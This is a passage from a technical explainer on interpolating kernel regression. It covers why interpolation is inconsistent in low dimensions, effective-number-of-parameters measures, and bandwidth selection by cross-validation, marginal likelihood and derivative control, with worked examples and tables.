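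The proof assumes that the dimension is odd and that the inputs come from a density on the unit ball that is bounded above and away from zero. It also assumes that the true function is smooth and nonzero somewhere, and that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The authors chose odd dimensions and two-valued noise to simplify the proof, and they expect the result to hold more widely. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, the excess error stays above a positive constant for every bandwidth at once, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data does not help.

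The proof compares the bandwidth to the typical spacing between inputs, which is about n^(−1/d).

- If the bandwidth is not much smaller than the spacing, the fit is smooth on that scale. It is wrong by exactly 1 at each training input because of the noise, and it cannot return to f straight away. It stays wrong over a small ball around each input. The balls shrink as n grows, but their number grows to match, and together they always fill a fixed share of the space.

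- If the bandwidth is much smaller than the spacing, the fit collapses towards zero between the points. Its average squared height falls to at most two thirds of that of f, which leaves a root-mean-square error of at least 18 per cent of the size of f.

Rakhlin and Zhai remark that it was not obvious in advance that the two arguments would cover every bandwidth between them.

Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and Parthe Pandit reached the same conclusion for a wider class of kernels in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*. They showed that interpolation is inconsistent at any bandwidth, including one chosen from the data. The class includes the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels, wrapped around a circle. The training inputs form an evenly spaced grid on the circle, or on a product of circles in higher dimensions, and the error is measured over the whole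 space. The result assumes that the noise has mean zero and finite variance. The true function must be non-zero, with a square-integrable first derivative and a convergent Fourier series (a representation as a sum of waves). The kernel's Fourier coefficients must fall steadily with frequency, on a scale that the bandwidth sets.

The regular grid is a strong assumption, but it gives an exact formula for the effect of noise. On a grid of n points, a wave of frequency k takes the same values as waves of frequency k + n, k − n, k + 2n, …. Because these waves agree at every grid point, the fit divides each observed wave among their frequencies in proportion to the kernel's Fourier coefficients. If the shares are w_1, w_2, …, which add up to 1, noise contributes σ² times w_1² + w_2² + …, averaged over the n distinguishable waves.

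A simplified kernel shows the consequence. Suppose it divides every observed wave equally among m frequencies. The sum of squared shares is 1/m, so noise contributes σ²/m. But the kernel also divides the true signal. It keeps only 1/m of each wave at the right frequency and puts the rest at wrong ones, and the squared errors add up to a fraction 1 − 1/m of the average squared height of f, written ‖f‖². The excess error is

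(1 − 1/m)‖f‖² + σ²/m

This is a weighted average of ‖f‖² and σ², so it is at least the smaller of the two, and n does not appear in it. A wide kernel has m = 1 and keeps all the noise in its error, while a narrow kernel has a large m and loses almost all of the signal. If the noise variance exceeds ‖f‖², every kernel of this kind does worse than always predicting zero.

Actual kernels do not divide the waves equally, but the paper's plots show the same pattern. For ten noisy points from a cosine, a wide Laplace kernel nearly joined the points with straight lines, and a very narrow one gave a curve near zero with a spike at each point. An intermediate one did not recover the cosine either. For 20 points, the calculated error was lowest when the kernel was about as wide as the spacing between points.

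An inconsistent method can still be useful. Joining the points with straight lines is inconsistent because noise always contributes 0.67σ² to the error, but the predictions may be acceptable if σ² is small. Researchers call this tempered overfitting, in contrast to catastrophic overfitting, where the error grows without limit. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) shows that, in a fixed dimension and without regularisation, the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically but the Laplace kernel does not. They differ because the eigenvalues fall exponentially for the Gaussian kernel and only polynomially for the Laplace kernel.

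The circular grid hides this difference because it has no ends and no large gaps. If shares add up to 1, their squares add up to at most 1, so noise on the grid never contributes more than σ², even for a wide Gaussian kernel. On an interval, a wide Gaussian kernel approaches polynomial interpolation, whose squared weights added up to 37.7 near the end of the ten-point example. The bound of σ² is therefore little reassurance when the inputs are scattered.

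These theorems also explain why the same kernels can work on images. On a grid, 10,000 points give 10,000 positions per axis in one dimension, ten in four dimensions, and barely more than one in 784. In low dimensions, the kernel must keep narrowing as data accumulate to average out the noise, and it then loses the signal. If the dimension d grows faster than log n, the number of positions per axis stays roughly constant, so the bandwidth can stay constant. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit also find that the constants in their noise term shrink exponentially with the dimension.

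The results for low dimensions apply to kernels with the same bandwidth at every input. *Learning Analysis of Kernel Ridgeless Regression with Asymmetric Kernel Learning* (2024) cites a long line of work in kernel regression and density estimation in which bandwidths that varied by region outperformed a single global one. The inconsistency theorems leave open how well kernels with varying bandwidths can perform when they interpolate.

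### Kernels with narrow spikes

A kernel can avoid the trade-off if it treats low and high frequencies differently. In the circle example, with 100 training points, the true function is made up of the five waves with frequencies from −2 to 2. A kernel that leaves those five at their own frequencies and divides each of the other 95 equally among 20 frequencies preserves the signal. Noise contributes (5 × 1 + 95 × 1/20)/100 = 0.0975 times σ², compared with σ² for the wide kernel.

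A single Gaussian or Laplace kernel cannot do this, because one bandwidth sets the scale for all frequencies, but adding a second, much narrower kernel makes it possible. The narrow kernel has nearly equal Fourier coefficients over a long range of frequencies. If its height is modest, it barely changes the wide kernel's large coefficients at low frequencies, but it dominates the tiny ones at high frequencies and spreads the noise among them. Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit added a narrow Laplace kernel to a wide one, and the resulting fit passed through all the data points and looked much like ridge regression between them.

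Haas and colleagues developed the idea in *Mind the spikes* (2023). They first proved another inconsistency result, for kernels whose function spaces are equivalent to Sobolev spaces, which contain functions with a given number of square-integrable derivatives. The Laplace kernel is one example, and a version of the theorem allows the bandwidth to vary. In a fixed dimension, a fit that interpolates noisy data can be consistent only if its derivatives are large. They then showed that "spiky-smooth" kernels, each the sum of a smooth kernel and a narrow spike, can interpolate and still learn at the best possible rate.

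The two-point example shows this with a continuous curve. The kernel is the sum of a Gaussian with similarity ρ = 0.9 between the inputs and a second Gaussian with a height of 0.44 and a bandwidth one tenth of the spacing between the inputs. Both outputs are 1. At the midpoint, five narrow bandwidths from either input, the second Gaussian contributes almost nothing, and the prediction is 0.83, the same as for ridge regression with λ = 0.44. At the training inputs, the second Gaussian adds the 0.19 by which ridge regression falls short, so the curve rises steeply to 1 at each input and then falls back.

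An analyst who uses such a kernel still has to choose the height of the spike. The best height depends on the noise and on f, as the best λ does, and df is n at every height.

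## Effective numbers of parameters computed at new inputs

The weight vector s(x) determines how noise in the training outputs affects a prediction at x, but df uses only the weight vectors at the training inputs. Three groups have proposed new-input effective numbers, which also use the weights at other inputs and can therefore differ between interpolating fits. For a linear smoother, all three depend on E‖s(x)‖², the sum of the squared weights averaged over new inputs x.

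### Predictive degrees of freedom

Luan and colleagues start from the new-input optimism of a linear smoother and leave out the excess bias, which depends on the unknown f. The remaining terms are

2σ² tr(S)/n + σ² × (E‖s(x)‖² − tr(SᵀS)/n)

Efron's theorem expresses fixed-input optimism as 2σ²/n times df. Taking the same factor out of this expression leaves the predictive degrees of freedom:

tr(S) + (n/2) × (E‖s(x)‖² − tr(SᵀS)/n)

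If every new input were a randomly chosen training input, the bracket would be zero and the formula would give df. For an interpolating fit, S = I and both traces equal n, so the formula becomes

n/2 + (n/2) × E‖s(x)‖²

The weights are squared because a prediction at a new input can move in the opposite direction to a training output. For example, if a least-squares line must pass through the origin, raising an output at a positive input lowers every prediction at negative inputs. If the signed weights were added up instead, positive and negative weights would cancel, even though each adds noise.

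When straight lines join the points, the squared weights add up to 2/3 on average across a gap, so the predictive degrees of freedom are n/2 + (n/2)(2/3) = 5n/6, or 0.833n. The same averaging gives the values for the other three rules for predicting between neighbours. These values hold for large n, when few new inputs fall outside the range of the data.

| Weight on the left output | Average sum of squared weights | Predictive degrees of freedom ÷ n |
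|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − z (straight line) | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| 1 − z² | 0.733 | 0.867 |
| cos(πz/2) | 0.727 | 0.863 |

Luan and colleagues also computed the ratio for interpolating splines, which are curves made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. They used 21 evenly spaced inputs and 10,000 random new ones. The last row of the table follows from their ratios.

| Degree of the spline | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
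|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive degrees of freedom ÷ n | 0.833 | 0.932 | 0.960 | 0.991 | 1.056 | 1.618 |
| Error from noise ÷ σ² | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 2.24 |

A ratio above 1 means that the average prediction is noisier than a single training output. All six splines have df = 21.

A jagged curve can have a low value. If the inputs are evenly spaced and the method averages all the outputs within a distance ω of x, the fit interpolates while ω is less than the spacing, because each training input has only its own output in range. As ω grows from half the spacing to the full spacing, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.75. When ω is just below the full spacing, the fit predicts the average of the two neighbouring outputs almost everywhere and jumps to the observed output at each training input. This fit scores lower than the straight lines because an equal average of two outputs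 is less noisy than an unequal one.

For least squares with p normally distributed features and p < n − 1, the expected value is (p/2) × (1 + n/(n − p − 1)). With 100 training points, that is 10.6 for 10 features, 76 for 50 and 545 for 90, so the measure no longer equals the number of coefficients, even for least squares. Past the point of interpolation, the expected value falls as features are added. It is n(p − 1)/(2(p − n − 1)) for minimum-norm least squares on independent standard normal features. The two analysts with 20 training points would get 32.2 for 30 features and 12.5 for 100, whatever the noise variance, although the 30-feature model predicts better when the noise is low.

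Luan and colleagues prove that adding features to a minimum-norm fit never raises the score if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They also tried 10,000 random correlation matrices, with 20 points and up to 100 features, and the score did not rise at 98.4 per cent of the steps.

### Counting only the variance

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, work with the variance of the predictions instead of the optimism. In least squares with p features, the fitted values have an average variance of σ²p/n. The variance at any input is σ²‖s(x)‖², so p equals the average of n‖s(x)‖² over the training inputs. Their generalised effective number of parameters keeps this formula but takes the average over any chosen set of inputs, such as a test set:

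average of n‖s(x)‖² over the test inputs

At the training inputs, the formula gives tr(SᵀS) rather than Efron's tr(S). Curth and colleagues chose this formula because tr(S) measures how strongly each training output affects the prediction at its own input, and a new input has no training output.

For k nearest neighbours, the generalised number is n/k at every input. If a method's weights are never negative and add up to 1, their squares add up to at least 1/n (equal weights) and at most 1 (all the weight on one output). The generalised number then lies between 1 and n, and dividing n by it gives an effective number of neighbours. The generalised number for joining the points with straight lines is 2n/3, so its effective number of neighbours is 1.5.

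The measure also extends to some methods that are not linear smoothers, such as regression trees, random forests, which average many trees, and gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time and fits each to the remaining errors. After training, each method's prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. But the weights depend on those outputs, so σ²‖s(x)‖² is no longer exactly the variance. Curth and colleagues treat the effective number of parameters as a measure of how much averaging the method does.

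### Matching least squares on new inputs

A method's df is the number of features at which least squares would have the same fixed-input optimism as the method. Patil and colleagues apply this idea to new-input optimism. Their reference model is least squares with n training points and d normally distributed features, where the true function is linear in those features. Calculating its optimism takes three steps.

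1. Least squares absorbs part of the noise, so the expected training error is σ²(1 − d/n).

2. The fit has no bias, and its variance at a new input is σ²d/(n − d − 1) on average. The new-input error is therefore σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)).

3. The difference between the two is σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

Neither the true coefficients nor the correlations between the features affect this result. To score another method, divide its new-input optimism by σ², call the result r, and find the d that satisfies

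r = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

This is a quadratic equation in d. With b = 2n − 1 + nr, the solution between 0 and n − 1 is

d = [b − √(b² − 4n(n − 1)r)] / 2

The score approaches n − 1 as the optimism grows without limit. For least squares on 90 normally distributed features, with a linear true function, the score is exactly 90, whereas the predictive degrees of freedom were 545.

The score has two forms. For the emergent form, the analyst trains the method on the real outputs, so the method's optimism includes any excess bias. For the intrinsic form, the analyst replaces the outputs with pure noise of variance σ², so the score measures how readily the method overfits noise. With a linear smoother, σ² cancels out of the intrinsic form, and r is 2/n times the predictive degrees of freedom, averaged over draws of the training inputs. The emergent form adds the excess bias divided by σ². Kernel ridge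 regression and other penalised least-squares methods have nonnegative excess bias on average, so their emergent score is at least as high as their intrinsic one.

For interpolating linear smoothers, the predictive degrees of freedom, the generalised number and the intrinsic score all rise with E‖s(x)‖², so they rank such fits in the same order.

The measures disagree more when an interpolating fit is compared with one that does not interpolate. The earlier fit to 10,000 points returns each output at its own input and averages the 100 nearest outputs everywhere else. Its generalised number is 100, the same as for ordinary nearest neighbours with k = 100, because the two methods make the same predictions at new inputs. Its predictive degrees of freedom are 5,050 and its intrinsic score is about 3,850, while ordinary nearest neighbours scores about 100 on both. These two measures are higher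 for the interpolating fit because they are based on optimism, which includes the gap between its training error of zero and its error at new inputs. The generalised number is based on variance, which does not include that gap.

### Lasso, nearest neighbours and forests

Patil and colleagues tested both forms of their score in simulations and measured the new-input error on large independent test sets. For the lasso, they used 200 training points and a signal as strong as the noise.

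With 30 features, of which 10 mattered, the lasso's intrinsic score matched its average number of nonzero coefficients, which is also its degrees of freedom. The emergent score was well above that number when the lasso kept few features. The two scores converged once the lasso kept slightly more than ten features, including nearly all of those that mattered.

With 300 features, of which 100 mattered, the scores differed. The intrinsic score fell further below df as the lasso kept more features. The emergent score was above df until the lasso kept about 100 features, and below it after that. Even when it kept 100 features, the lasso had found only about half of those that mattered, so bias remained a large part of the emergent score.

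The forest experiment used 2,000 points and 50 features. Patil and colleagues first grew a single tree until its training error reached zero, then averaged more and more such trees. The df rose to its ceiling and stayed there, but both new scores fell as they added trees.

Allerbo and Schön found the opposite in a smaller simulation with 20 points and one input dimension. Their version of the Patil score rose with the number of trees, while the generalised number fell. One possible reason is that they grew each tree on a bootstrap sample, a random resample that leaves out some training points. A single tree then does not interpolate the training data, and averaging more trees can lower the training error as well as the test error. If the training error falls faster, the optimism rises even though the predictions improve.

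Patil and colleagues also compared ridge regression, nearest neighbours and random forests, each at its best setting, on 200 points with 100 features. When the true function was linear, ridge regression predicted best but had a much higher emergent score than nearest neighbours. On data designed to suit forests, the forest predicted best and had a much higher score than either of the others. Choosing the method with the lowest score would have missed the best predictor both times. With more data, ridge regression eventually had a lower score than nearest neighbours on the linear problem. The forest never had both the lowest error and the lowest score at any sample size up to 1,000.

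This can happen because low optimism only means the training error is close to the error at new inputs. An average of many neighbours can miss the training outputs by almost as much as it misses new ones.

### Very narrow kernels

Interpolating fits all have zero training error, so differences in training error cannot mislead the analyst. They also have the same df, which makes them the natural fits on which to test the new scores as selection rules.

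One example uses ten inputs spaced 0.2 apart on the interval from −1 to 1, and a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 0.01 and λ = 0.

1. Neighbouring inputs are 20 bandwidths apart, so K is almost exactly the identity matrix and s(x) is almost exactly k(x).

2. The squared weight on the i-th output is exp(−(x − x_i)²/ℓ²), and the area under this bump is ℓ√π = 0.0177.

3. Ten such bumps on an interval of length 2 give E‖s(x)‖² = 10 × 0.0177/2 = 0.089.

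The predictive degrees of freedom are therefore 5 + 5 × 0.089 = 5.4, compared with 10 for nearest neighbours. The next table compares four fits to the sine example, sin(2πx) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The calculation joins the two ends of the interval into a circle to remove edge effects.

| Interpolating fit | Predictive degrees of freedom | Generalised number | Intrinsic score | Emergent score | New-input error |
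|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 0.24 |
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 0.16 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.17 |
| Straight lines | 8.3 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 0.52 |

An analyst who chose the model with the lowest predictive degrees of freedom, generalised number or intrinsic score would pick the narrow kernel, whose error is about three times that of the straight lines. An even narrower kernel would score lower. As ℓ shrinks to zero, the predictive degrees of freedom approach 5, the generalised number approaches 0 and the intrinsic score approaches 3.5. Predictions between the points are then almost always zero, so they have almost no variance.

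The effective number of neighbours also stops making sense here, because dividing 10 by the generalised number of 0.886 gives 11.3 neighbours when there are only ten training points. The limits of 1 and n are derived by assuming that the weights add up to 1, but the weights of a narrow kernel add up to almost 0 between the points.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would not solve the problem. For example, one such fit returns each output at its own input and the mean of all ten outputs everywhere else. Its generalised number is 1, the lowest possible for a method that averages, but its new-input error is 0.60. The three scores omit bias, and a method can always reduce its variance by ignoring the data.

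The same weakness appears when λ can vary. Luan et al. and Patil et al. prove that in ridge regression, the predictive degrees of freedom and the intrinsic score both fall steadily as λ grows. Choosing λ to minimise either one would therefore shrink every prediction to zero.

A given score also does not identify a single bandwidth. In simulations of Gaussian kernel regression with a very small λ, Allerbo and Schön found that both the generalised number and the Patil score rose over some ranges of bandwidth and fell over others. When λ is above zero, the generalised number is low both for a very narrow kernel, which predicts zero at most new inputs, and for a very wide one, which predicts close to the mean.

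### The emergent score and circularity

In the sine example, the emergent score ranks the four fits correctly because it includes bias. But an interpolating fit has zero training error, so its new-input optimism equals its new-input error. Its emergent score is that error divided by σ² and converted to the scale of least squares. An analyst must know or estimate the errors of the narrow kernel (0.52) and the kernel with ℓ = 0.16 (0.17) before computing their scores of 7.5 and 5.2, and could already choose between the fits using those errors.

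Classical statistics estimates df in order to estimate prediction error. Patil and colleagues say they do the reverse and "presume an estimate of prediction error in order to estimate degrees of freedom". For real data, they suggest estimating prediction error by cross-validation and subtracting the training error. The calculation also needs σ², which they consider at least as hard to estimate. In its place, they suggest using the error of the best-predicting model available, so the analyst has to compare the models before calculating df.

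Allerbo and Schön make a broader objection in their May 2026 paper on measuring complexity. They argue that both the generalised number and the Patil score are in effect defined through the generalisation error, so they cannot serve as independent measures of a model's complexity. Their Proposition 4 gives a precise version for the generalised number. If the training and test outputs are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance σ_y², then

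expected new-input error = σ_y² × (1 + generalised number/n)

The test output has variance σ_y² and the prediction s(x)·y has variance σ_y²‖s(x)‖². Both have mean zero and they are independent, so their expected squared difference is the sum of their variances. Averaging over the test inputs gives the formula.

The proposition assumes the outputs contain no signal. If f is not zero, the new-input error also includes the squared bias, which the generalised number does not measure. For the narrow kernel in the sine example, the formula with σ² in place of σ_y² gives 0.098, but the actual error is 0.52. If the true function were zero everywhere, 0.098 would be correct and the narrow kernel would be the best of the four fits.

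The objection therefore applies more strongly to some scores than to others. The generalised number, the predictive degrees of freedom and the intrinsic score are each equivalent to the error that a method would make on pure noise, and they select models poorly because the real error contains more than that. The emergent score is equivalent to the real error when the fit interpolates. For other fits, it is equivalent to the gap between the new-input and training errors, which can rank methods in the wrong order, as it did for ridge regression and nearest neighbours.

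### The case for the new scores

A score defined through prediction error is flawed only if it has to predict that error. Patil and colleagues offer theirs mainly for interpreting and comparing models, and its two forms together show how much of a model's optimism comes from bias. They extend this split to covariate shift, where the test and training inputs come from different distributions. They compute the score for all four combinations of signal and shift, each present or absent, and then average the effect of adding each one first and adding it second.

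In a simulation with a linear true function, nearest neighbours had the smallest intrinsic score, ridge regression had the smallest share due to bias, and random forests had the smallest share due to the shift. A single estimate of prediction error would not separate these sources.

Curth and colleagues suggest using the generalised number to select models when labels are scarce, because computing it requires test inputs but not test outputs. They tried this with gradient boosting on the MNIST digits, varying tree size and learning rate, and kept the combinations whose squared training error fell below 0.0001 within 500 rounds. Among these nearly interpolating models, the one with the lowest generalised number also had the lowest test error. It did about as well as the best model that stopped short of interpolation, which they picked using the test labels.

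They call the result "anecdotal evidence", and it comes from one method. The candidates also differed from the narrow kernel in how their weights were chosen. Boosting uses the training outputs to decide which points to average, so its weights already contain some information about f, whereas the weights of a Gaussian kernel with a preset bandwidth contain none.

The fullest answer to the missing bias comes from Luan and colleagues, who do not select on predictive degrees of freedom alone. They estimate the new-input error as

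training error + estimated excess bias + (2σ²/n) × predictive degrees of freedom

To estimate the excess bias, they compare each point's ordinary residual with the residual it would have if the method had not trained on that point. For least squares, this held-out residual is the ordinary residual divided by 1 − S_ii, so they don't need to refit the model. They then subtract the part of the difference that noise alone would produce. The estimate can be negative when p is close to n, in which case they set it to zero.

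The result is close to leave-one-out cross-validation but more stable. In simulations with 50 points and up to 120 features, it varied much less when the number of features was near the number of points, and it chose model sizes closer to the best one than leave-one-out or five-fold cross-validation did.

Luan and colleagues also applied it to cancer death rates in counties around the Great Lakes, with 22 possible predictors and 1,000 random splits of the data. The table gives the test error of the chosen model divided by the lowest test error of any candidate.

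| Selection rule | 40 training counties | 150 training counties |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive degrees of freedom with estimated bias | 1.172 | 1.075 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 1.290 | 1.075 |
| BIC | 1.301 | 1.045 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 1.351 | 1.078 |
| Cp | 1.473 | 1.108 |
| AIC | 2.063 | 1.110 |

The new rule had a clear advantage with 40 counties but none with 150, where BIC did best. Luan and colleagues also used 598 other counties to estimate the noise variance and the correlations between predictors for the new rule, while cross-validation did not use this extra information. None of the candidate models interpolated the data, since none had more than 22 predictors.

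## Criteria that can choose between fits with equal counts

Luan and colleagues estimate bias from held-out residuals. These residuals do not fall to zero when a fit passes through every training point, so cross-validation can rank such fits even when they have the same df.

### Cross-validation when the training error is zero

Generalised cross-validation divides the training error by (1 − df/n)². For an interpolating fit the ratio is 0/0, but in kernel ridge regression it has a finite limit as the penalty goes to zero.

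1. The residuals are y − Sy = λ(K + λI)⁻¹y, so the training error is λ²yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y/n.

2. The trace of I − S is λ tr(K + λI)⁻¹, so 1 − df/n equals λ tr(K + λI)⁻¹/n.

3. Dividing the training error by the square of this quantity cancels λ²:

   score = n yᵀ(K + λI)⁻²y / (tr(K + λI)⁻¹)²

At λ = 0, K + λI reduces to K. With two training points and outputs of 1 and 1, both entries of K⁻¹y are 1/(1 + ρ) and the trace of K⁻¹ is 2/(1 − ρ²), so the score is (1 − ρ)². It is 0.01 for the wide kernel with ρ = 0.9 and 1.00 for the narrow one with ρ = 0.0001. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the score becomes (1 + ρ)², and the narrow kernel has the better score, 1.00 compared with 3.61, although all four fits have df = 2.

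Leave-one-out cross-validation has a similar shortcut. Hastie and colleagues show that at λ = 0 the held-out residual at point i is the i-th entry of K⁻¹y divided by the i-th diagonal entry of K⁻¹, which avoids refitting the model n times. The two-point case is easy to check. Without the second point, the fit is the kernel function centred on the first, which predicts ρ at the second input. The output there is 1, so the squared error is again (1 − ρ)².

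When df is below n, the denominator of generalised cross-validation is the same for all settings with equal df, so the setting with the lowest training error gets the lowest score. In the earlier comparison at df = 5, the quartic has a lower average score than the fit that halves the outputs when f is constant (0.18 against 1.09), but a higher one when f is the sine (1.83 against 0.54).

### Cross-validation with ten points

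With only ten points, the sine example shows how cross-validation can go wrong. The table gives the leave-one-out error, averaged over the noise, for the four interpolating fits when the inputs are 0.2 apart on a circle.

| Interpolating fit | New-input error | Average leave-one-out error |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Straight lines | 0.16 | 0.37 |
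| Gaussian kernel, ℓ = 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The kernel with ℓ = 0.16 has the lowest score, and its actual error is close to the best. Nearest neighbour scores worse than the narrow kernel, although its actual error is less than half as large. A held-out point is 0.2 from the nearest remaining one, while a new input is never more than 0.1 from a training point. The sine changes a good deal over a distance of 0.2, so holding points out inflates nearest neighbour's score. This distortion would shrink with more points on the same interval.

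Generalised and leave-one-out cross-validation can also give very different results. With ten evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1 and a Gaussian kernel so wide that the fit approaches the degree-nine polynomial, the error on new inputs is about 0.7. The generalised score averages 0.92, but the leave-one-out error averages about 900. Nearly all of that error comes from the two end points, because each is predicted by extrapolating from the other nine points.

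The generalised score is unreliable on a single data set, although it looks much the better estimate here. In this limit it depends on the outputs only through one weighted sum, which can be near zero by chance. The score falls below 0.25, low enough to compete with that of a good bandwidth, in about 40 per cent of noise draws, while the leave-one-out error falls that low in about 1 per cent. Leave-one-out is therefore safer when there are few points and the bandwidths tried include very wide ones.

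### Accuracy in large samples

Large samples remove most of these problems for ridge regression. Hastie and colleagues let n and the number of features p grow in proportion, with independent features of equal variance and random true coefficients. They prove that the leave-one-out error converges to the new-input error, uniformly over any range of λ between two positive constants. Minimising the leave-one-out error over such a range therefore gives the same new-input error in the limit as using the best λ, provided the range contains it. The same holds for generalised cross-validation. The theorem does not cover λ = 0, although they derive the formula for that case.

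*Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Wei and colleagues, 2021) closes this gap. Its theorem allows correlated features, fixed coefficients, and a range of λ that includes zero and some negative values. A negative λ can be best when p exceeds n and the signal lies in favourable directions. The main conditions are a linear true function, coefficients of bounded size, and a covariance matrix with eigenvalues bounded above and away from zero. If p/n tends to 1, the lower end of the range rises to zero and the theorem no longer covers the interpolating fit, which predicts worst when p/n is near 1.

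They also prove that the two forms of cross-validation agree in the limit even if the true function is nonlinear. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) extends the accuracy result to true functions whose departure from linearity vanishes as n grows. Its simulations use 100 training points and noise variance 1. The table gives the average error on new inputs when the true function is linear.

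| p/n | Best λ | λ from generalised CV | λ from leave-one-out | Minimum-norm fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 11.05 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 40 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

Both versions are least accurate just above p = n, but they still avoid the minimum-norm fit's very large error. At p/n = 40, the λ they select is negative on average.

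*Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression* (Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani, 2022) extends both methods beyond squared error to the full distribution of prediction errors.

Generalised cross-validation is less dependable outside ridge regression. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that, in a linear model with independent features of equal variance, it fails to converge to the true error at almost every stopping time, even though early stopping closely resembles a ridge penalty. Leave-one-out cross-validation does converge. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023) gives a corrected score for averages of finitely many ridge fits and proves that it is consistent. *ROTI-GCV* (2024) develops another version for data matrices whose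 distribution stays the same when the features are rotated, a class that includes some data with dependent rows.

None of these theorems covers a Gaussian kernel in one or two dimensions. If every bandwidth interpolates and predicts badly, cross-validation can at best find the least bad one, even if it estimates error accurately.

### The marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability model for an unknown function. It gives the function's values at any list of inputs a joint normal distribution, with mean zero and the kernel similarities as covariances. If the noise variance is λ, the average function given the data is exactly the kernel ridge fit. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that the model assigns to the observed outputs, and the analyst chooses the setting that maximises it. This is equivalent to minimising

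yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y + log det(K + λI)

The first term measures how poorly the outputs match the model. At λ = 0 it equals the penalty on size and roughness that kernel ridge regression multiplies by λ, so it is large for a fit that needs large cancelling coefficients. The second term is the sum of the logarithms of μ_i + λ. It is low for a wide kernel, which concentrates its probability on smooth functions. Without it, the first term would favour kernels that allow any function.

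With two points, λ = 0 and outputs of 1 and 1, the sum is 2/(1 + ρ) + log(1 − ρ²). This is −0.61 for the wide kernel (ρ = 0.9) and 2.00 for the narrow one (ρ = 0.0001). With outputs of 1 and −1, the first term becomes 2/(1 − ρ), and the sums are 18.34 and 2.00. The lower sum therefore selects the wide kernel in the first case and the narrow one in the second, as cross-validation does. The two criteria also nearly agree for outputs of 1 and 0.9, where the marginal likelihood is highest at ρ = 0.995 and the cross-validation score is lowest at ρ = 0.994.

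In the ten-point sine example on the circle, the sum averages 2.9 for ℓ = 0.16 and 5.9 for ℓ = 0.01. For ℓ = 1.3 and evenly spaced points on the interval, the smallest eigenvalue of K is around 10⁻¹³, so ordinary noise raises the first term to about 10¹². The log-determinant offsets this by only about 100. The marginal likelihood therefore penalises the wild curve far more heavily than generalised cross-validation does.

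This is partly because setting λ = 0 assumes that the outputs contain no noise, which makes small irregularities between neighbours almost impossible under a wide kernel. An analyst with noisy data should set λ to the noise variance relative to the height of the kernel, or estimate it along with the bandwidth. The criterion measures how probable the data are under an assumed distribution of functions and does not estimate prediction error, so a badly chosen kernel can lead to a poor choice of fit.

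### Controlling the derivative

Interpolating kernels that are too narrow and those that are too wide both produce steep curves. *Bandwidth Selection for Gaussian Kernel Ridge Regression via Jacobian Control* therefore looks for the bandwidth at which the fitted function has the smallest slope. With d input dimensions and a largest distance L between training inputs, its approximate slope is proportional to

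(1/ℓ) × 1/(n exp(−[((n − 1)^(1/d) − 1)πℓ/(2L)]²) + λ)

The factor 1/ℓ comes from the steepest slope of a single kernel function and is large for narrow kernels. The other factor approximates the size of (K + λI)⁻¹, which grows as the kernel widens and K becomes nearly singular. The derivation combines an upper bound for the first factor with a lower bound for the second, so their product is not a bound on the slope. In the paper's plots for temperature data, the product follows the general shape of the true slope quite well.

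At λ = 0 the minimum has a closed form:

ℓ = (√2/π) × L/((n − 1)^(1/d) − 1)

For inputs spread evenly over a cube, the fraction is roughly the distance between neighbours, so the rule sets the bandwidth to about 0.45 times that distance. Ten evenly spaced inputs from −1 to 1 give ℓ = 0.11, which is about right for the sine. A positive λ raises the bandwidth by a factor of at most √3.

The outputs affect only the constant of proportionality. The rule also gives 0.11 for a constant function, although a much wider kernel with some regularisation would average out more of the noise. As n grows, the bandwidth shrinks in proportion to the spacing, so each prediction still relies on about the same number of neighbours. This may explain why the rule matched or beat the alternatives in most of the paper's smaller experiments but did worse than cross-validation when n was large.

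Allerbo and Jörnsten compared the methods on five larger data sets with λ = 0.001, using 100 random samples of 10,000 observations from each. The table gives the mean R² on test data.

| Data | Derivative control | Generalised CV | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen fibre quality | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Appliance energy use | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| California house values | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
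| Protein structure | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| UK black smoke | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Derivative control took about 0.3 milliseconds, while the other two methods took between 200 and 590 seconds, so it makes sense for a first guess. But its losses on house values and protein structure are large enough that cross-validation is the better choice for an analyst who has ten minutes.

The marginal likelihood did worse than its behaviour on ten points suggested. On some of the smaller data sets, the search for its maximum stopped at a local optimum, and for one temperature series the chosen bandwidth was so large that the fit missed the daily pattern. This is a fault of the search, and running it from several starting points might have avoided the problem.

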